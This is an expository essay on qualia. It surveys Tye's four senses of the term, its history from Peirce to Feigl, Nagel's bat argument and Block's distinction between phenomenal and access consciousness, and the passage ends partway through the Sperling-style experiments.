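# Qualia: What Nagel, Block, Chalmers, Dennett and Frankish Mean by the Word and Why They Disagree

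## What "qualia" means and where the word comes from

Qualia (singular: quale) are the felt aspects of experience, such as how freshly brewed coffee tastes, how a stubbed toe hurts or how turquoise looks. Someone who stubs a toe pulls the foot back, says "ouch" and believes that something is wrong. The toe also hurts, and philosophers call the way it hurts a quale. Qualia are familiar, but philosophers disagree about what kind of thing they are and whether a complete account of the brain would explain them.

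Thomas Nagel, Ned Block and David Chalmers all take the felt side of experience to be real and hard to explain. Daniel Dennett denied that there are qualia, and Keith Frankish holds that experiences only seem to have a felt character. Crane (2000), in *The origins of qualia*, finds this disagreement odd. People who argue about whether numbers exist agree on what numbers would explain, namely mathematical practice. But nobody brings in qualia to explain how things seem. Facts about qualia are facts about how things seem, so everyone ought to be able to check them. When asked what qualitative states are, Block gave Louis Armstrong's reply about jazz, that anyone who has to ask will never know. "How can there be such extreme disagreement about what is obvious?" Crane asks, and a good part of his answer is that the two sides mean different things by the word.

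### Four senses

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* entry, Michael Tye distinguishes four uses of the word. He gives the example of a customer in a paint store staring at a bright turquoise patch.

In the broad sense, a person's qualia are whatever qualities she notices when she attends to what her experience is like. Seeing turquoise, for example, is different for her from seeing dull brown. Philosophers call this a difference in phenomenal character, which is what it is like for a subject to have a given experience. She learns about it by introspection, the way a subject finds out about its own current mental states. If she is shown a patch of turquoise paint, she looks at it to learn that it is turquoise, and introspects to learn that it looks turquoise to her. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, philosophers have traditionally thought of introspection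 as a kind of inner perception that is less prone to error than outer perception. The broad sense leaves open what the qualities are, so they could turn out to be states of her brain, or even properties of the paint. Tye thinks it is difficult to deny that there are qualia in this sense, although the most thoroughgoing illusionists do deny it.

A narrower sense comes from the sense-datum theory of perception. On this theory, the customer is directly aware only of a sense-datum, an inner, non-physical, picture-like item, and the turquoise of that item is the quale. Tye compares this to a painting of a dalmatian, in which a viewer can notice both the dog and the blobs of paint. The dog corresponds to the experience's representational content, which is how the experience represents the world as being. This content can be accurate or inaccurate. The customer's experience represents something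 turquoise in front of her, which would be false if coloured lighting made a white patch look turquoise. The blobs correspond to intrinsic properties, which a thing has regardless of its relations to other things. Mass is the usual example, whereas weight depends on gravity. Sense-datum theorists held that intrinsic features of the inner picture are qualia, and that these features alone determine what the experience is like.

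A philosopher can believe in qualia without believing in an inner picture. In what Tye calls perhaps the most common recent usage, the customer's quale is an intrinsic, non-representational property of her experience, and the experience itself may just be an event in her brain. She can find this property by introspection. It is a mental counterpart of the visible turquoise, and properties of this kind alone determine what her experience is like. It can also vary while representational content stays the same, so another customer's experience might represent the same patch as turquoise but feel different. That last condition causes most of the controversy. Representationalists, including Tye, think that what an experience is like depends on what it represents, so they reject intrinsic, non-representational qualia but accept qualia in the broad sense. Tye lists Nagel and Block among the philosophers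 who believe in the intrinsic, non-representational kind.

The most demanding sense adds three requirements. The customer's turquoise quale must also be ineffable, so that no description would convey it to someone who had never seen the colour. It must be non-physical, so that no examination of her brain would reveal it. And it must be something she cannot be mistaken about. Tye finds this usage in Dennett, whose own list of four properties overlaps with it.

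How serious a problem qualia pose for a theory of mind depends on which of these properties a philosopher means by the word. Physicalism is the view that the physical facts fix all the facts. If it is true, any world that matched ours down to the position of every particle would match it in everything else, including pains and colours. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, meaning its relations to inputs, other mental states and behaviour. For a functionalist, pain is roughly whatever state results from injury, causes distress and a desire for relief, and makes people groan and pull away. A creature without a brain like ours could in principle be in that state. Non-physical qualia are incompatible with physicalism, and intrinsic, non-functional qualia are incompatible with functionalism, a distinction that Crane takes from David Braddon-Mitchell and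 Frank Jackson. Both incompatibilities hold by definition, so they don't show whether such qualia exist. Given the distinction, a physicalist can accept intrinsic qualia as long as they are physical. And, as Tye warns, a philosopher who says there are no qualia may still agree that there is something it is like to look at turquoise.

Even in the broad sense, people disagree about how far qualia extend. Tye's list includes perceptual experiences (tasting liquorice, handling a piece of fur), bodily sensations, felt emotions and moods such as boredom. Galen Strawson would add thoughts, because he holds that understanding a sentence or suddenly remembering something has its own feel, beyond that of any accompanying images. Tye thinks there is nothing felt in such cases beyond the inner voice that reads the sentence out, the mental pictures and the flickers of tension or excitement.

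Defenders of "cognitive phenomenology", as Strawson's side is called, argue from self-knowledge. A person can think, hope or dread that there are cherry lollipops in the candy jar, and she normally knows at once which of these she is doing. Defenders find it hard to see how she could know this unless each attitude has its own feel. The argument seems weak for hope and dread, because they bring ordinary emotions with them. Two thoughts that differed in feel but came with the same imagery and emotions would be better evidence, but it is not obvious that introspection supplies such a pair. The dispute is also partly verbal, since some writers restrict "qualia" to sensory experience from the start.

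### From Peirce to the mind-body problem

*Quale* is Latin for "of what kind". Histories usually credit Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of American pragmatism, with bringing the word into philosophy in 1866, though it already existed in English. In a chapter on its early history, Brian Keeley traces its origin in English to the nineteenth century and finds it used regularly in philosophy and psychology from the 1870s, often in discussions of pleasure and pain or the experience of space.

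The 1866 date is also doubtful. Tye's bibliography gives it for one of Peirce's Lowell Lectures, but the passage that Crane quotes under that date appears in Peirce's *Objective Logic* and is probably later. In that passage, Peirce asks his listeners to confirm what he says by introspection. But in *On a New List of Categories*, in 1868, he called introspection untrustworthy on whether we find qualities directly in our impressions. There, "quale" is a term of logic with no special connection to feeling. When someone says that a stove is black, the stove is a quale because it has the quality blackness.

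The passage on feeling is the one that later philosophers remember. Peirce imagines a man who can see only the green element of light. Everything looks more intensely green to him than anything a normal eye can see, but he never notices because everything looks that way. Peirce uses the case to separate the quality of an experience from the vividness that attention gives it. He then finds a quale in every combination of sensations that forms a real unity, including purple, each work of art, and each day and week, and he finds "a peculiar quale to my whole personal consciousness". This notion is much wider than the modern one. It is also doubtful whether the green-sighted man's quale would count as one for Tye, who includes only qualities that a subject can access by introspection.

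One part of Peirce's idea lasted. He held that each quale is what it is in itself, without reference to any other, which sounds much like an intrinsic property. Champagne (2016), in *Can Pragmatists Believe in Qualia?*, argues that Peirce reached this idea by logical analysis. We can consider red apart from everything it is related to, even though, as Peirce said, nobody is ever in a state of pure feeling. If Champagne is right, the first qualia were what remains when a thinker sets aside all relations, and nobody had to find them by introspection.

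The technical use comes mainly from the American philosopher C. I. Lewis's *Mind and the World Order* (1929). Lewis distinguished two elements in knowledge, what experience gives us and how the mind interprets it. The given stays the same however we think about it, and qualia are its recognisable qualities, which can recur in different experiences. They are not properties of physical objects, since the same blue surface produces many different colour qualia as conditions change. Lewis also thought that qualia have no names, so we can only point to them indirectly, with phrases such as "looks like" or by saying when they occur. He held that if one person's qualia were exchanged for others that kept all the same relations, "no social interest or interest of action" would suffer. He also denied that we have knowledge of qualia, because he thought knowledge always goes beyond what is immediately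 given.

Lewis held that these qualities belong to the presentation of the given rather than to physical objects. Crane thinks it does little harm to call this presentation a sense-datum and to call qualia its properties. The idea of sense-data at first claimed only that experience presents us with something. H. H. Price, a British philosopher, wrote in 1932 that when he sees a tomato he can doubt whether it is a tomato or a piece of painted wax, but he cannot doubt that something red and round is present to him.

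The more extravagant idea came from thinking about hallucination. Suppose someone hallucinates a tomato, and the experience is exactly like seeing a real one. If every experience has an object, then the hallucination also has one, which is red and round but cannot be a tomato, because there is no tomato. Since the two experiences are alike, one might conclude that their objects are of the same sort. On this reasoning, nobody ever sees a tomato directly, and people are instead directly aware of a non-physical thing that looks like one.

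By the second half of the century, few philosophers could accept sense-data. Many of them, following J. L. Austin's attack in 1962, blamed the theory on a misguided search for foundations for knowledge that could not be doubted. Crane thinks this is unfair to Price, whose claim was about what experience is like. He gives more weight to the naturalism of the period, which ruled out non-physical objects outside the mind. Philosophers kept the idea of qualia but could no longer treat them as properties of sense-data. They also still had Lewis's reasons for not treating them as properties of physical objects: the physical basis of colour is complicated while colour as we experience it seems simple, and perhaps two people could look at the same object and have different colour qualia. The only remaining option was to treat qualia as properties of the experience itself.

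If Crane is right, the move from properties of the given to properties of experience happened by elimination, which should make us less confident that a moment's reflection is enough to reveal intrinsic properties of experience. This does not show that there are no such properties, and Crane does not claim that it does. He adds that "property of experience" is ambiguous, because representing something as turquoise is also a property that an experience can have. He prefers qualia of this representational kind, but suspects that it would be less misleading to stop talking about qualia at all, given what most people now associate with the word.

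Lewis used qualia in a theory of knowledge and did not connect them with the mind-body problem. Crane traces that connection to Herbert Feigl's 1958 essay *The "Mental" and the "Physical"*. Lewis had denied that we know our qualia, but Feigl thought that we do, by direct acquaintance. If he is right, a physicalist has to explain what we know. Feigl stated the argument that a purely physical description leaves this knowledge out, but he did not conclude that physicalism is false. Later philosophers did, and qualia became the standard objection to physicalist and functionalist theories.

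By then the word had largely lost its connection with sense-data. Writers came to use it interchangeably with "phenomenal character", or with the phrase Nagel made famous in 1974, "what it is like". People can use this newer vocabulary without accepting a theory of perception, but it is not completely neutral. Crane, borrowing a point from M. G. F. Martin, notes that "how something looks to you" can mean how things are with you when you look at it, or how the thing itself appears to be. Someone who tries retsina for the first time learns what it is like to taste it. Many philosophers think she has obviously learned something about her own experience, but Crane finds it at least as natural to say that she has learned something about the wine.

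## Nagel: experience is tied to a point of view

Thomas Nagel's essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), which made the phrase "what it is like" famous, responded to a wave of attempts to reduce the mind to something physical. Reducing a thing here means showing that it is really something science describes in more basic terms, as chemists did when they found that water is H2O. Nagel complained that every reductionist had a favourite example, such as lightning or the gene, and that none of them helps with consciousness, the one thing that makes the mind a special problem.

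Nagel holds that an organism has conscious experience if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism, for the organism itself. He means how it is for the subject, not what the experience resembles, though philosophers still argue about exactly what the phrase says. He calls this feature the subjective character of experience, which is roughly what others call phenomenal character. The philosopher Timothy Sprigge had proposed much the same condition in 1971. B. A. Farrell had asked in 1950 what it would be like to be a bat, but saw no difficulty for materialism in the question. In the 2024 anniversary edition of *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, Nagel says that he had not read Sprigge and had forgotten Farrell.

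The criterion is already a problem for functionalism. Nagel points out that we could ascribe any set of functional states, or of states that are about things, to a robot that behaved like a person but experienced nothing, so an analysis in those terms leaves out subjective character. He admits that such robots may be impossible, since perhaps anything complex enough to behave like a person would have experiences, but he argues that we couldn't discover this just by analysing the concept of experience. He doesn't deny that experiences cause behaviour, only that a list of their causes and effects fully describes them.

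### Why a bat

Nagel chose bats as his example because they are mammals, so few people doubt that they have experiences, but their senses are very unlike ours. People are less sure about wasps or flounders. Most bats find their way by sonar. They emit rapid high-pitched shrieks, and their brains compare the shrieks with the returning echoes. This lets them judge the distance, size, shape, motion and texture of things about as precisely as we do by vision. No human sense works this way, and Nagel sees no reason to think that sonar feels like anything we can experience or imagine.

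Someone might try to imagine being a bat by picturing herself with webbed arms, flying around at dusk catching insects in her mouth, and spending the day upside down in an attic. According to Nagel, this tells her at most what it would be like for *her* to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. She can add to her own experiences, take parts away or modify them, but she is still working with human experience. Even if she could slowly turn into a bat, nothing in her present make-up lets her imagine the experiences she would have at the end. She can form a rough idea of a bat's experiences, since bats presumably feel some version of pain, fear and hunger, and sonar is a kind of three-dimensional perception of what lies ahead. But she can't conceive of the specific character of these experiences.

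Nagel argues that we have reason to believe in facts we cannot conceive, such as what it is like to be a bat. He imagines intelligent Martians, utterly different from us, trying to work out what it is like to be human. They might fail, and conclude that we have only some general mental states, such as perception and appetite, with no precise character. We know that they would be wrong, because we know what it is like to be us. We would make the same mistake if we denied that a bat's experience has a precise character. The argument is good as long as we know our own experience in the way we think we do, which Dennett and Frankish dispute.

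The bat example became much more famous than the argument it was meant to support. Nagel now describes the example as a subsidiary step towards his conclusion about reduction. Bernard Williams separated the question of what we can imagine from the question of reduction in *A Passion for the Beyond*, his London Review of Books review of a later book by Nagel. Most of us can imagine the smell of vinegar, and none of us can imagine how scrambled eggs taste to a cockroach, but in both cases we still have to say how the experience is related to physical changes in the organism.

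### Why reduction seems to fail

A successful reduction starts from how a thing appears to us and then leaves the appearance behind. In *The Limits of Objectivity* (1979), Nagel describes this in three steps. First, we realise that our perceptions result from things acting on our bodies. Next, we notice that the properties that cause our perceptions also affect other objects and can exist when nobody perceives them, so they need not resemble the way they look or feel. Finally, we try to describe those properties without relying on any particular creature's senses. This description omits colours, smells and sounds, and keeps only structure that any rational being with enough mathematics could understand.

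In one example from Nagel's 1974 essay, a Martian without sight could understand lightning as an electrical discharge as well as we do, but would never understand our visual concept of it. The flash is only how lightning appears to creatures with eyes, so we get closer to what lightning is by ignoring the flash. Similarly, we can set aside how sound seems to us and learn that it is a wave in air.

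It seems we can't set aside how an experience appears to the subject, because that is what we wanted to explain. Nagel asks what would be left of what it is like to be a bat if we removed the bat's viewpoint. If the character of an experience is fully comprehensible only from one point of view, a more objective description takes us further away from it.

Sundström (2002), in *Nagel's Case Against Physicalism*, points out that the strangeness of bats is not enough for Nagel's argument. The sightless Martian has no more access to the look of lightning than we have to a bat's experience of sonar, yet lightning is reducible. So Nagel also needs the premise that being like something for its subject is essential to an experience, whereas the flash is not essential to lightning. A physicalist could reply that what an experience is like is only how we identify it, and that its real nature is neural.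 Nagel finds it hard to make sense of a gap between how an experience appears and how it really is. But he is less firm about this than his critics sometimes suppose, since near the end of his essay he says philosophers have done very little work on the question.

Sundström also sketches a way for physicalists to accept what Nagel says about bats. If representationalists are right that what an experience is like depends entirely on what it represents, then finding out everything a bat's experiences represent would give us all the material there is for understanding what they are like. We still couldn't put ourselves into the bat's state, but we can describe completely how leopards run without being able to run like them. Sundström thinks that physicalists have less to say about why there is anything it is like at all. Easy access to information does not seem to explain this. There is something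 it is like to hear a refrigerator buzzing faintly while one is busy, even though attending to the sound takes some effort. The belief that there is a cup somewhere in the building comes to mind just as easily, but there seems to be nothing it is like to have that belief when one isn't thinking about it.

### Two things Nagel does not claim

By a point of view, Nagel means a type that many individuals can share. He denies that each person's experience is private, though readers often take him to be saying that it is. One person can know what another's experience is like if the two are similar enough, and Nagel thinks that this understanding comes in degrees. A sighted and hearing person cannot grasp the experience of someone deaf and blind from birth. But some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking or tapping a cane, and a person who knew what that was like might get a rough idea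 of bat sonar. Nagel also doesn't think that we are infallible about our experiences.

One passage in Nagel sounds more like a claim that experience is private. He writes that when he looks at the *Mona Lisa*, his experience has a quality that someone looking into his brain would find no trace of. That would be true of a human observer as much as a Martian. Sundström suspects that this is why some commentators find a doctrine of privacy in Nagel, but he doubts that the passage commits Nagel to one. He also thinks physicalists can deny that the observer would find no trace of the quality. If experiences are brain states, the observer is looking at the experience and its qualities without recognising them. We shouldn't expect those qualities to look like the painting, any more than we expect a text about pink pigs to be pink.

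Nagel concludes that we do not understand how physicalism could be true. He is also often misread as trying to refute it, but he says it would be wrong to conclude that physicalism is false. To understand a claim that one thing *is* another, such as "mental events are physical events", we usually need some idea of how two such different descriptions could refer to the same thing. An early Greek philosopher who was told that matter is energy would have understood the words but had no idea what made the statement true. According to Nagel, we are in the same position when somebody tells us that pain is a brain process.

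We might still have evidence for physicalism. Nagel imagines someone who knows nothing about metamorphosis and locks a caterpillar in a sterile safe. Weeks later he opens the safe and finds a butterfly. If he knows the safe stayed shut, he has good reason to believe that the butterfly is or once was the caterpillar, even if he has no idea how. (Nagel suggests that he might imagine a tiny winged parasite inside the caterpillar that ate it and grew.) Nagel thinks we have some similar reason to believe that sensations are physical processes. Tümkaya notes in *A Novel Reading of Thomas Nagel's "Challenge" to Physicalism* that some commentators take Nagel to hold that physicalism is true. That is stronger than anything Nagel says in 1974, but it is no further from the text than the popular view that he disproved physicalism.

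### Objective phenomenology, and what we can learn about bats

Nagel ends the essay by proposing that we develop an "objective phenomenology", a way to describe experiences so that beings who could never have them would understand. At present we can think about the character of an experience only by imagining having it, but an objective phenomenology might tell a person blind from birth something about what it is like to see. Comparisons such as "red is like the sound of a trumpet" are useless for this, as anyone who has seen red and heard a trumpet can confirm. Nagel has more hope for structural features of perception. He gives no worked example, but similarity is an obvious candidate, since a blind person can understand that orange is more like red than like green. Aspects of experience that we could describe in this way might also be easier to explain physically.

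Nagel expected objective phenomenology to capture only part of experience. In his 1979 lecture, he says we should be able to work out the structure of a sense we lack by observing creatures that have it. But even a very complete objective phenomenology of a cockroach's sense of taste would not tell us exactly how scrambled eggs taste to the cockroach. He concludes that some of reality is beyond objective understanding, because he finds it absurd to say that the qualities left out are not real.

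Dennett denied that studying bats from outside must fail to reveal what it is like to be one. If someone imagines a bat perceiving, by sonar, an eagle swooping towards it with its talons spread, a critic can ask how far away the eagle is, since bat sonar only works within a few metres. Experimenters could also test whether the sonar is fine enough to distinguish spread feathers from closed ones. Dennett proposed that we keep rejecting such stories until critics have no positive grounds for rejecting the ones that remain. He thought we should then tentatively accept those as accurate accounts of what it is like to be a bat, and that we already treat each other this way. He also took up the philosopher Kathleen Akins's point that someone acquainted with the intrinsic qualities of a bat's experience still wouldn't know what it is like to be a bat if she knew nothing about how its perception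 and behaviour were organised.

Akins (1993), in *What is it Like to Be Boring and Myopic?*, goes further and argues that bats may not have a point of view at all. She imagines a pilot inside the bat who reads dials showing the range and direction of an insect, and argues that a simple control system could do the pilot's job without representing a world of objects. Allen-Hermanson, in *Strong Neurophilosophy and the Matter of Bat Consciousness*, finds the evidence weak. Akins relies on evidence that neurons in the bat's auditory cortex respond only to narrow features of a sound, but so do many neurons in the human auditory cortex. A bat that misses a moth at the last moment keeps pursuing it rather than going back to searching. Bats also use their eyes. In one experiment, partly deafened bats of the species Akins discusses used sight to avoid strings 2 mm thick in dim light. Akins also needs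 the premise that an animal without unified representations of objects has no experience, which no recording from a bat's brain could establish.

Nagel can accept nearly all of this research, because it is the kind of work an objective phenomenology would need. Allen-Hermanson also notes this, and reports that Akins herself admits she has no reply to Nagel's original puzzle. The remaining dispute is over whether a complete account of the bat from outside would leave anything out. Nagel says it would omit the exact character of the experience. Dennett said nobody had given a good reason to think that anything interesting or theoretically important was out of reach.

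More facts about bats won't settle that, since neither side can compare the finished account with the bat's own experience. Nagel's best evidence is the human case, where we seem to know something that the Martians would miss. He is therefore relying on what people know about their own experience. He makes the same appeal in a 2017 review of Dennett in The New York Review of Books, where he writes that Dennett asks us to ignore what is "glaringly obvious". This fairly states why most people side with Nagel, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks that what seems obvious here is a mistake.

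### One state with two aspects

In a second essay in the 2024 edition, Nagel says he wants to resist dualism, both the kind that claims there is a separate soul and the kind that claims a living organism has mental properties distinct from all its physical ones. He agrees that we can conceive of a body exactly like ours with no inner life, a case Chalmers uses against physicalism. But Nagel thinks our concepts may mislead us about what is possible.

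Nagel explains how in a footnote to the original essay. To imagine a pain, we put ourselves into a state that resembles pain. To imagine that a certain brain state is absent, we put ourselves into a state that resembles *seeing* that it is absent. These two acts of imagination are independent, so we can always combine them. Pain will then seem separable from its brain state even if one can never occur without the other. In *Conceiving the impossible and the mind-body problem* (1998), Nagel adds that the connection is necessary, but that we cannot discover it just by thinking. He hopes that people will one day watch a brain at work and say, with real understanding, that this is what tasting chocolate looks like from the outside.

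In the 2024 edition, Nagel suggests that an experience and its brain state are two aspects of one thing, for which we do not yet have a concept. For example, dehydration causes thirst, and thirst makes an animal drink, but only by way of internal detectors, nerves and muscles, and the sensation itself does not depend on any of these. If we traced the causes inward and the effects back to their origin, we would reach a central state where they meet. Nagel proposes that this state necessarily feels like thirst from the inside and necessarily has a certain physical character from the outside. Neither aspect causes the other. The view goes back to Spinoza, and philosophers call it dual-aspect theory or neutral monism.

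Nagel concedes that defining such a state as "both mental and physical" does not make it exist. We would need a theory that showed why the two aspects go together, as the kinetic energy of molecules explains why the temperature and pressure of a gas at constant volume rise together. He has no such theory and calls his proposal pure speculation. He also says that if physical concepts and laws could explain equally well everything that happens between dehydration and drinking, we would have no more reason to accept his monism than to accept dualism with experience as a mere side effect of the brain. This is a large risk for his proposal, because physicalists expect to find such an explanation.

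Whether Nagel's monism counts as physicalism depends on how physicalism is defined. If physicalism is only the claim that the physical facts determine all the facts, his monism seems to qualify, since anything in the same physical state as a thirsty animal would have to feel thirsty. Nagel still rejects materialism, because he thinks even a full physical description of that state would leave out its inner aspect.

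### Does Nagel believe in qualia?

Nagel does not use the word "qualia" in the 1974 essay or in the material he added in 2024. Sundström lists the terms Nagel does use, including "conscious experience", "phenomenological features" and "facts of experience", and notes that Nagel switches between them without comment. Nagel clearly accepts qualia in the broad sense. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tye also counts him among believers in intrinsic, non-representational qualia, but it is less clear that he is one.

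Two passages support Tye. Nagel says that we cannot analyse subjective character in terms of "intentional states", meaning states that are about something. He also writes that if mental processes are physical, there is something it is like, "intrinsically", to undergo certain physical processes. But in his footnote to that word, he explains that the physical state would have to feel the way it does, and that the feeling would not be a separate effect that might have been missing. He doesn't say there that the feeling is independent of what the experience represents.

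Under Tye's definition of qualia, two experiences could represent the same thing and feel different, but Nagel never claims this in the essay. His remark about intentional states implies only that representing something is not enough to make a state conscious. A philosopher could agree with that and still think that what a conscious state is like depends on what it represents. Tye's listing is a reasonable guess about Nagel's sympathies, but the bat argument does not need qualia of that kind.

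## Block: experience is not the same as access to information

Nagel thought that no list of an experience's causes and effects fully describes it. Ned Block agrees, and he thinks people overlook this because they use the word "consciousness" for several different things. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, Block (1995) compares these people to experimenters in seventeenth-century Florence who used one term, "degree of heat", for both heat and temperature. When they compared heat sources by whether each could melt paraffin, source A ranked hotter than source B. When they compared them by how much ice each could melt in a given time, B ranked hotter. The results looked paradoxical only because the experimenters were measuring two quantities under one name.

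### Two kinds of consciousness

Phenomenal consciousness is experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Block says he cannot define this without going in a circle, but he isn't embarrassed, because philosophers have a poor record of defining anything in more basic terms. He can only point to it, using rough synonyms such as "experience" and examples such as seeing, hearing, smelling, tasting and having pains. He also includes thoughts, desires and emotions.

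John Searle explained consciousness by pointing to the states of awareness that begin when we wake up and continue until we fall into a dreamless sleep, go into a coma or die. Block objects that this points to too much, because our ability to reason and talk about what we perceive also comes back when we wake up.

That ability is roughly what he calls access consciousness. A state is access-conscious if a representation of its content is "poised" for three uses:

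1. as a premise in reasoning
2. in the rational control of action
3. in the rational control of speech

Someone who sees a kettle boiling can infer that the tea will soon be ready, get up to switch the kettle off, or mention it to a friend. A state whose content is available for reasoning, action and speech in this way is access-conscious, but not all three uses are necessary. Block gives speech the least weight because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states, although a report is often the best practical evidence of access.

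Whether a mental state is access conscious depends on what the rest of the system can do with its content. A thought that is available for reasoning at one moment may not be at another. Block compares this to his car, which is accessible to him now but won't be when his wife has it. But every pain has to feel like a pain, whatever else is going on in the person's mind.

Block makes the controversial claim that phenomenal properties are distinct from any cognitive, intentional or functional property. A cognitive property essentially involves thought, an intentional property makes a state be about something, and a functional property can be defined in terms such as those of a computer program. If Block is right, both functionalism and representationalism are false as accounts of experience. He defends the claim elsewhere, partly with imagined cases such as a whole country organised like a mind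 and people with inverted colour experiences. He expects little disagreement that we have experiences, or that many of them represent the world. He also accepts that a difference in what an experience represents often makes a difference to how it feels. For example, hearing a sound as coming from the left feels different from hearing it as coming from the right.

Most of the 1995 paper doesn't depend on the controversial claim, because two concepts can differ even if they pick out the same thing. Block tells readers who are uncomfortable with phenomenal consciousness to look closely at access consciousness as a good candidate for what phenomenal consciousness really is, although he doesn't believe the two are the same.

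### Blindsight, superblindsight and the drill

People with damage to the primary visual cortex typically have blind areas in their field of view. If an experimenter flashes a line in one of these areas and asks what the patient saw, the patient says "nothing". Yet some of these patients can reliably guess whether the line was vertical or horizontal, an ability called blindsight. The information is in the patient's brain and affects what he says, but Block does not count it as access-conscious, because the patient can't use it as a premise until he has heard his own guess. If we also take his word that he sees nothing, he has neither phenomenal nor access consciousness of the line.

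Block then imagines a patient who learns to prompt himself to guess, without an experimenter offering him a choice. This "superblindsighter" announces that there is a horizontal line in his blind field, but adds that he doesn't see it. The information simply comes to him, as some people just know what time it is or which way is north. He can reason from it and act on it. According to Block, the state of his visual system is access-conscious but not phenomenally conscious. (His *thought* that there is a line may well have a feel of its own, but Block's example is about the perceptual state that produces the thought.)

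Block found no real cases of superblindsight. A patient known as GY sometimes knew there was a stimulus in his blind field while claiming to see nothing, but he seemed to have some kind of sensation. So superblindsight shows at most that access without experience is conceivable.

Dennett did not accept even this much. *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness* (Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues, 2025) quotes his reply that Block was "inflating differences in degree into imaginary differences in kind". Dennett thought that differences in how much content states have and how much influence they exert cover all the varieties of consciousness. Superblindsight is a weak example against him, because a patient who knows only that there is a line has much less information than someone who sees it. To separate feeling from detail, Block would need a patient who had all the information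 that sight provides and still insisted that he saw nothing. We can be less confident that we can conceive of such a patient.

Block gives an everyday example of experience without access. Suppose you are deep in conversation, and at noon you realise that a pneumatic drill is digging up the street outside and has been for some time. Block thinks you were experiencing the noise all along but had access to it only from noon. Many people will recognise this, but Block admits that the example relies on introspection, which he calls the first word on phenomenal consciousness, though not the last. Other explanations would seem just the same to you at noon. Your ears and brain might have registered the drill without your experiencing it, and kept enough of a record for you to realise that it wasn't new. Or you might have noticed the drill several times that morning and forgotten.

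### A fallacy about what consciousness is for

Block introduced the distinction to expose a mistake in arguments about the function of consciousness. The psychologist Anthony Marcel pointed out that a thirsty blindsight patient does not pick up a glass of water in the blind part of his visual field. Block allows the example, although these patients probably can't make out the shape of a glass. Several writers concluded that consciousness must enable us to use information in reasoning and action, since the patient is not conscious of the glass and doesn't use the information about it.

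Block replies that the patient lacks both kinds of consciousness, and that the lack of access is enough to explain the behavior. Information about the glass never gets to the mechanisms that control reasoning and action, so the patient doesn't reach for it. Nobody needs an experiment to discover that those mechanisms have this function. The fallacy is to infer from this obvious function of access that *experience* has the same function.

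Block thinks Searle's discussion of epilepsy also confuses experience with access to information. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield had described patients who went on walking, driving or playing the piano during a seizure, but in a mechanical way. Searle took them to be totally unconscious and concluded that consciousness makes behaviour more flexible and creative. Block asks why we should think that these patients had no experiences. One of them threaded his way through a crowd, so he presumably saw the people he avoided. He had obviously lost the ability to plan and make decisions. Searle had written elsewhere that an inattentive driver cannot be totally unconscious of the road, because then the car would crash. Block points out that this doesn't fit with an unconscious epileptic driving home, unless "unconscious" means something different in each case.

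Experience might still have the function these writers gave it. Block considers it a bold hypothesis, not a fallacy, to propose that blindsight patients lack access *because* they lack experience. He suggests that experience could be like the water in a hydraulic computer, which the machine needs even though an electrical computer could do the same calculations without it. He also takes the apparent absence of superblindsight seriously as a sign that experience and access are closely connected in people. He objects only that his opponents never argued for such a connection, because they hadn't distinguished experience from access.

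### What Block means by "qualia"

In his article *Qualia* (1995), written for *A Companion to the Philosophy of Mind*, Block defines qualia as the experiential properties of sensations, feelings, perceptions and, in his view, thoughts and desires. They include the way it feels to see, to smell or to have a pain. He thinks the existence of qualia in this sense is hard to deny. Philosophers disagree about whether qualia can be characterised in intentional, functional or purely cognitive terms. If qualia are defined as properties that can't be characterised this way, their existence becomes controversial too.

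Block complains that Dennett made the definition even more demanding. In some of his writings, Dennett supposed that qualia are essentially non-relational, that believing you have one is the same as having one, and that they have no scientific nature. Block blames this on letting "an opponent of qualia define the term." He thinks a defender of qualia should allow that our beliefs about them can be mistaken and that science can investigate them. For Block, qualia might be physiological states, and their scientific nature might even turn out to be relational. For example, someone who sees red for the first time can then recognise that feel when it recurs, and the state she recognises could turn out to be a relational state of her brain.

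Tye is therefore a little misleading when he classifies Block under "intrinsic, non-representational qualia". Block denies that an experience's representational content accounts for all of its feel, but in this article he leaves open whether qualia are intrinsic. He is also much friendlier to physicalism than believers in qualia are popularly thought to be. He writes that the most powerful arguments for qualia presuppose that qualia depend on the brain, so that two people in exactly the same brain state could not differ in their qualia.

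Block's complaint about Dennett seems fair. If neither Nagel nor Block thinks we are infallible about our experiences, an argument against infallible qualia does not refute them. But Block's definition relies on the word "experiential", which he says we can explain only by pointing. That definition will not be much help to someone who doubts there is anything to point to.

### Seeing more than we can report

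If experience and access are different, an experiment might find one without the other. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment George Sperling published in 1960. He showed people a grid of letters and numbers, such as three rows of four, for 50 milliseconds. They said they could see all or almost all of the characters, but could name only about four. In other trials, Sperling played a tone just after the grid disappeared to tell them which row to report, high for the top, medium for the middle and low for the bottom. People could then name all or almost all of the characters in that row. Since they didn't know in advance which row it would be, information about nearly the whole grid must have outlasted the grid.

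Block took part in this kind of experiment and reported that he saw all or almost all of the letters, as specific shapes and not as a blur. In 1995 he suggested that he was phenomenally conscious of all the letters at once but had access to only a few of them.

Later experimenters made the memory last longer. Block, in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* (2007), describes a study that Rogier Landman and colleagues published in 2003. They showed people eight rectangles for half a second, then a blank screen, then eight rectangles again. A line pointed to one rectangle, and the participant had to say whether its orientation had changed. When the line appeared only with the second display, people could keep track of about four rectangles, after a correction for guessing. When it appeared with the first display, they could keep track of almost eight.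 The important result is that they could still keep track of six or seven when the line appeared during the blank, even 1.5 seconds after the rectangles had gone.

Ilja Sligte and colleagues showed participants up to 32 figures and gave them a lot of practice. When the cue came late in the blank period, participants had about 16 figures available, and this store lasted for up to four seconds. Once the second display appeared, the number fell to a little over four. The researchers also checked whether the effect was just an afterimage in the eye. A flash of light immediately after the first display removed the extra advantage of high-contrast figures, which leave strong afterimages. A flash about a second later had no effect, but a patterned image at that point cut performance to the usual four or so. This suggests that the longer-lasting store is in the cortex, not the retina.

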